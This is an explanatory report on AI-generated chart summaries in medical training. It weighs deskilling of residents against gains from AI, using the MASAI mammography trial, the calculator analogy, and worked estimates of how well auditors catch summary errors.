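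In a harder version, every fact in the draft is right but the emphasis is wrong. A note might list a minor rash before the chest pain, or put the findings in an order that implies a different line of reasoning. The student has to rearrange it and explain why. Raka and colleagues also want students to estimate how many errors they caught and compare the estimate with the real number. The same exercise could test clinicians who told Ipsos that they could spot a bad answer unaided.

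Raka and colleagues say their exercises still need testing. The University of Missouri's medical school uses a simpler exercise, in which students read AI output and identify which parts are accurate and which are invented, but AAMC's article gives no results. The closest supporting evidence comes from the simulated charts in Oregon, where trainees found more planted problems after a debriefing.

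As described, the exercise trains editing rather than chart review, because the student checks the draft against a conversation she has just had. A teacher could easily adapt it by taking a simulated chart, writing a summary that doesn't mention the wrong antibiotic dose and changes one diagnosis, and asking residents to correct the summary. To find the missing dose, they would have to read the chart. The Oregon residents had ten minutes with each chart, so a session with a debriefing could probably fit into an hour, not counting the time faculty need to build the case. A hospital could reuse the chart every year, as long as residents didn't share the answers.

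Such a test shows whether a resident can find errors when she knows they are there, but not whether she will look for them on an ordinary morning, when most summaries seem fine. Raka and colleagues similarly point out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. Hospitals can't safely plant errors in real patients' summaries to see whether residents look for them, but they could check the audit logs to see whether residents who do well on the test also open the chart at work.

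### Days without AI

Most of these educators also want trainees to do some work without AI. Raka and colleagues recommend "AI-off" exercises, in which residents write a full note after a simulated visit, spread throughout training rather than held in one block. Shafazand and colleagues would require regular AI-free encounters with patients, with the frequency depending on seniority. Ochsner's slides suggest replacing one written assignment in each teaching block with an oral case presentation, without notes or AI.

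Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, compares doctors to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months so that autopilot doesn't erode their flying skills. The comparison suggests testing attendings as well as residents, though few of the other proposals include attendings.

A little evidence suggests that people lose skills when they never work without a tool. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost their automated software after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody knows whether an occasional day without the software would have prevented this, or how many such days a resident would need. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes following trainees for several years at programs that adopt scribes early and at similar programs that wait, testing both groups regularly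 with the AI off. Those tests could at least show how quickly skills fade.

The time residents would lose by working without AI on some days is easier to estimate. If a scribe saves a resident 94 minutes a day and she works without it one day in ten, she loses a tenth of the time saved. Summaries seem to save less. Staff in the Duke trial finished each chart 3.7 minutes faster with the search tool, so a resident with six patients might need another 22 minutes on a day without it. The trial's tasks differed from prerounding, so this is only a rough guide.

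A program that wants residents to practice chart review would have to turn off the chart summary. Turning off only the scribe lets a resident practice writing but leaves her dependent on the summary. Raka and colleagues' AI-off exercise starts from a simulated conversation, so it wouldn't test chart review either. Turning off summaries for two of a resident's six patients each day would be more useful and less disruptive than an occasional day without any AI.

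### Rules for residents

No accreditor, hospital or residency program appears to have published a rule specifically about residents' use of AI chart summaries, but some have general AI policies. The *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence in GME* from UnityPoint, a US health system, sets out accepted uses of AI in residency training but exempts familiar tools such as UpToDate and drug-interaction alerts. In Canada, Queen's University tells its family medicine residents and faculty that they share responsibility for learning about AI, and that patients should know when it contributes to their care or their records.

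National requirements change slowly. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programs, posted a major revision of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) for comment in September. The revision is proposed to take effect on July 1, 2028, so an intern who began in 2026 could read summaries for two years before any new requirement applied to her program. Shafazand and colleagues argue that accreditors need evidence before they can set policy on scribes, and there is even less evidence on summaries.

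Medical schools aren't far ahead. Raka and colleagues looked at public materials from the 25 US schools with the most federal research funding. By May 2026, two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the curricula they found explicitly covered scribes. The researchers compare this to the arrival of electronic records, when many schools restricted students' access and didn't teach them to use the records properly, so interns started work unprepared. A program that bans AI summaries would risk repeating this, because its graduates would first use the summaries in jobs without supervision.

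Even where hospitals have rules, clinicians may not know them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 27 percent of clinicians knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organization. About a third of those, or fewer than one in ten of everyone surveyed, knew of guidelines for checking the AI's accuracy.

### Time for patients and teaching

Some educators think AI will help residents learn by giving them and their teachers more time. KevinMD's *How AI scribes can rescue clinical education from burnout* (2026) argues that students learn a great deal from hearing doctors explain their reasoning, such as why one diagnosis is likelier than another, and that doctors with unfinished charts and full inboxes stop explaining. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Education* also predicts that AI scribes will relieve fatigue and leave trainees more time for learning and for patients.

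This is a serious argument, but the two sides disagree less than they might seem to. Lomis suggests that programs examine each task AI might take over, ask whether residents learn anything from it, and find another way to teach whatever would be lost. Residents learn very little from typing out a normal physical exam for the fortieth time or searching 300 old notes for the date of a colonoscopy, so a summary could take over that search with little loss of learning. But working out why a patient's kidneys are failing is a large part of what residents are there to learn.

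It's less clear that the saved time will be used as these educators hope. Sixty-one percent of clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey said AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care, but this was their own impression. Shafazand and colleagues found no published study of whether residents build better relationships with patients when scribes reduce their paperwork, and estimates from small pilots differ on how much time residents save. A hospital could also use the time to give each resident another patient.

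A residency program could protect teaching by setting aside part of whatever time AI saves. If AI saved each resident only 20 minutes a day, that would add up to more than six hours a month, and one of those hours would be enough for a simulated chart with a debriefing.

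## Whether doctors still need to be able to read the whole record

Setting aside time for simulated charts makes sense only if doctors will still need to read charts. Robert Wachter tells AAMC that medical students and their teachers should ask which "old things" students no longer need to learn. Searching a whole record without AI could reasonably be one of them.

### The case for letting the skill go

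Medicine has dropped skills before. An essay on KevinMD (2026) says the physical exam became less important as scans and lab tests improved. Some of the skills doctors lost weren't very reliable. EBSCO, which sells clinical reference software, says in a blog post that the physical exam is notoriously bad at showing how well the heart's main pumping chamber works and often misses fluid in the abdomen. A patient with a failing heart is probably better off with portable ultrasound, even though many educators worried that it would erode exam skills.

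Unaided chart review isn't very good either, since the Oregon trainees missed most of the problems in their charts. Doctors also don't have time to read everything. Patterson and colleagues note that emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes for each, including the exam, tests and treatment. That is far too little time to read the median chart, and nearly 4 percent of patients arrive with one longer than *War and Peace*. Training can't solve this, and doctors who lose the ability to read a whole record are losing a skill they rarely had time to use.

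If a doctor using AI summaries misses less than she used to miss alone, her patients gain, even if she would now do worse without the summaries. She could spend the time she saves at the bedside, where a patient might mention a drug he buys himself that isn't in his chart. The KevinMD essay predicts that doctors who are good at examining patients will become more valuable as AI takes part in more decisions.

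### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI assistance can improve outcomes comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

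Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that AI cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, without significantly more false alarms.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer were missed. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, which met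 the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

Radiologists using AI did a little over half the reading and probably missed no more cancers. That is impressive, though the gain in sensitivity may make the result look slightly better than it is. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates work out to only about 11 fewer cancers found between screenings (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, and some might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

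A radiologist also still read every mammogram in the trial. A hospital that copied the trial's design for charts would have a doctor review every chart and use AI to choose which ones needed a second reader, but hospitals are introducing summaries to avoid that much reading.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it marks a place to look, because a doctor can check the mark quickly, whereas checking a conclusion written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it yourself. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. If he is right, a chart summary is harder to check than a highlighted mammogram.

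The researchers also didn't test the radiologists without AI afterward. Most of them presumably learned to read mammograms before they had AI, so the trial can't show how well people would do with AI if they had never learned to read mammograms alone.

### When a doctor has to open the chart

The comparison with ultrasound fails on one important point, which is verification. An ultrasound shows the heart itself, so nobody needs a stethoscope to verify it. A doctor can verify a summary only against the chart, so if she has lost the skill of reviewing charts, she can't find what the summary left out.

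Summarizing software that follows general instructions about what matters may drop a detail that is trivial for most patients but crucial for someone with a transplant or a rare disease. These patients often have very long charts too, so the software has to leave out more. Their doctors need to be able to search the record for things the software's designers didn't think of.

Outages are a weaker reason to preserve everyone's skill. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) warned that AI could create single points of failure in health systems. If a hospital's summary software stops working, every ward loses it at once. *Comments on: When technology advances faster than competence* (Matsubara, 2026), a letter about obstetrics, argues that discussing future practice as if AI were absent is no longer realistic, but agrees that emergencies deserve special attention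 because AI may not always be available.

A hospital can probably prepare for a rare outage by planning for extra staff and fewer admissions. If a cyberattack takes down the whole record, doctors will have no chart to read, so skill at reading charts probably won't help.

Still, doctors may first lose the part of the skill they would need most. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Similarly, a resident without her usual summary would probably remember where the medication log is but might not think to open it.

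Doctors also remain responsible for what they miss. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, showed 19 US physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and asked how they would use it. One said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. He cites an opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

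A doctor who missed the ibuprofen would have trouble defending herself, since the medication log was available to her. Sparrow and Hatherley predicted that fear of lawsuits would lead manufacturers to flag anything that might be relevant, so that doctors could end up reading more instead of less. If hospitals decide that doctors no longer need to read charts, they should also accept responsibility for what the summaries omit, because it would be unfair to let the skill lapse and still blame the doctor.

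### The calculator analogy

People who worry little about deskilling often bring up calculators. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de-skilling to up-skilling* that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems, and that AI will similarly free doctors to manage and validate AI systems and to spend more effort on human skills such as empathy. Evidence from schools supports the claim about calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem solving.

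A student with a calculator still has to choose which calculation to do, whereas summary software selects the facts that seem to matter before the doctor has thought about the patient. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of difference might make generative AI more harmful to skills than earlier tools, but they say the hypothesis has limited support so far.

People are also bad at noticing when a calculator is wrong. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave college students math problems and an on-screen calculator rigged to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, the calculator added 15 percent to two answers. For 1994 minus 1942, it gave 60 instead of 52, and only 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem corrected the answer or entered the calculation again. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did.

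In the second experiment, the calculator added 120 percent to its answers. Of the students who used it for the subtraction, 61 percent reacted, compared with only 15 percent of those who used it for the division. Some students saw bare numbers, while others read a story in which the subtraction gave a grandmother's age, so the error made her well over 100. Students who read the stories were more likely to notice the large errors. A doctor who has met the patient may have a similar advantage over one who has only read a summary.

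Students with better number skills noticed more errors in all three experiments, although they used the calculator about as often as everyone else. This is a correlation, but it suggests that understanding a task helps people check a tool even when they rely on it. Offering students a chance to win a gift card raised their math scores but didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator. Doctors have far more at stake, but fear of a lawsuit may not help them notice errors either.

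The analogy therefore supports giving up some of the searching while keeping the equivalent of number sense. A doctor may not need to be able to search ten years of notes without AI, but she does need to know that a creatinine of 1.9 needs an explanation and where to look for one. It is unclear how many charts she must read to learn this.

Oettl and colleagues also claim that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI fully automates a task. That seems backwards for summaries, because losing the skill of checking them matters most while they still need checking. If the software never made a serious mistake, doctors could lose that skill without much harm.

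### What checking catches

A simple example with invented figures shows how the skill of checking compares with other ways to reduce errors. Suppose software writes 1,000 summaries, and 50 of them contain one serious error each. Doctors check a random 20 percent of the summaries against the chart and catch 60 percent of the errors in those they check. About 10 of the 50 errors are in the checked summaries, so doctors catch about 6.

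| Invented scenario | Serious errors in the summaries | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check 20%, and a check finds 60% of errors | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Doctors check 20%, and a check finds 40% | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Doctors check 80%, and a check finds 40% | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| Doctors check 80%, and a check finds 60% | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| The software makes half as many errors, doctors check 20%, and a check finds 40% | 25 | 2 | 23 |

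When doctors check 20 percent of summaries, those who have lost a third of their skill miss only two more errors. If they check 80 percent at that lower skill, they catch 16 errors, far more than skilled doctors catch by checking 20 percent. Halving the software's errors prevents 25 of them before anyone checks a summary. On these numbers, a hospital should put its money into better software first.

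Raising the checking rate from 20 to 80 percent means 600 more checks, which would take 60 hours at six minutes each. Skill also matters more when doctors check more often. The same loss of skill would lead them to miss eight additional errors at 80 percent, compared with two at 20 percent.

The table's least realistic assumption is that doctors check at random. A good doctor opens the chart when something in the summary seems odd. Suppose her suspicions lead her to check 200 summaries that contain 25 of the 50 errors, instead of the 10 she would find in a random sample. If she catches 60 percent of the errors in the summaries she checks, she would catch 15. If she lost both her sense of when to be suspicious and a third of her skill at checking, she would catch 4, which is 11 fewer. The table may therefore greatly understate the value of skill.

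### Auditors who miss errors

Chart-review skill matters more when a hospital uses it to judge the software. Suppose auditors check 1,000 summaries containing 50 errors against the charts but find only 40 percent of the errors. They will report 20 errors, a rate of 2 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. If the hospital withdraws any tool with an error rate above 3 percent, it will keep this one by mistake.

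A hospital could also mistake a decline in its auditors' skill for an improvement in its software. If the true error rate were 5 percent, auditors who found 60 percent of errors would report a rate of 3 percent. If they later found only 40 percent, the reported rate would fall to 2 percent even though the software had not changed.

Auditors could also mislead the hospital about what to fix. Suppose 35 of the 50 errors are omissions and 15 are unsupported statements, and the auditors find 7 of the omissions and 13 of the unsupported statements. They would still report 20 errors, but most would be unsupported statements. The vendor might then work on those while the software kept leaving out drugs.

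A hospital can correct for missed errors if it measures what share its auditors miss. It could mix summaries containing planted errors into the ones they review. If the auditors found 40 percent of the planted errors, the hospital could divide a reported error rate of 2 percent by 0.4 to estimate a true rate of 5 percent. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

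Two auditors could also review the same summaries independently to estimate the total number of errors, including those both missed. If each found 20 errors and 8 were the same, the estimate would be 20 times 20 divided by 8, or 50. But auditors tend to miss the same difficult errors, which makes the estimate too low. If they found 12 of the same errors, the estimate would fall to about 33, which is still closer to the truth than the 20 each auditor found.

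Doctors at the bedside can't work out how well a tool performs overall, however skilled they are, because they see its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction tool from Epic that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

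### Every doctor or a trained group

Hospitals might do better with a few excellent auditors than thousands of mediocre checkers. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) excerpts an essay in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. A classic example is that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Medicine already works this way, with radiologists reading scans and pharmacists checking doses for everyone else.

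Physicians in the study by Emén and colleagues needed about 24 minutes for each very long chart. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 summaries would take some 400 hours, which two or three people could do in a month. No hospital appears to have published results from such a group.

But auditors usually find errors after doctors have acted on them. They could discover that the software ignores the medication log and get the vendor to fix it, which would help thousands of later patients but wouldn't stop the man with pneumonia from getting his next dose of ibuprofen. To prevent that dose, they would have to review every chart before a doctor used the summary, and the hospital would lose most of the time it had hoped to save.

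Auditors also need doctors to report problems. Most of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed felt an urgent need to start audits and correct errors, because others might act on the same mistake. But they weren't sure whether their feedback would count as medical documentation that a lawyer could use against them. A hospital that wants reports will have to settle that question first.

The first auditors would be doctors who learned to review full charts, like the former manual operators Bainbridge described. If residents stop learning chart review, hospitals will eventually have nobody to replace those auditors.

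The most sensible approach is probably to expect more chart-review skill of some doctors than of others. Every doctor should be able to review the last few days of labs, fluids and drugs without help, and to look further back when something doesn't fit. Fewer doctors, including auditors and those who teach residents or treat patients with rare and complicated conditions, need to be able to piece together a patient's whole history without AI. Natali and colleagues expect many physicians to spend more of their time overseeing AI and checking its output, but doctors will do that poorly if they can't read a chart.

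Like an intern, an auditor gets practice at chart review only if she reads the chart and writes down what matters before she opens the summary. For the same reason, she should consult software that flags possible errors only after her own review. She should also spend part of each week treating patients so that she keeps learning which details change a decision.

Planted errors would help here too. If only 5 percent of summaries contain real errors, anyone auditing them would start to skim. Planting more gives auditors a reason to keep looking and immediate feedback on what they missed.

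Sánchez proposes regular tests of unassisted skill in units that use AI for procedures or reading images, but says nobody knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. For auditors, the detectable decline can be roughly estimated. A hospital would need about 100 planted errors in each round to have about an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 60 to 40 percent in the share of errors auditors catch. With one error per chart and 24 minutes per chart, a round would take about 40 hours, or a day for a team of five.
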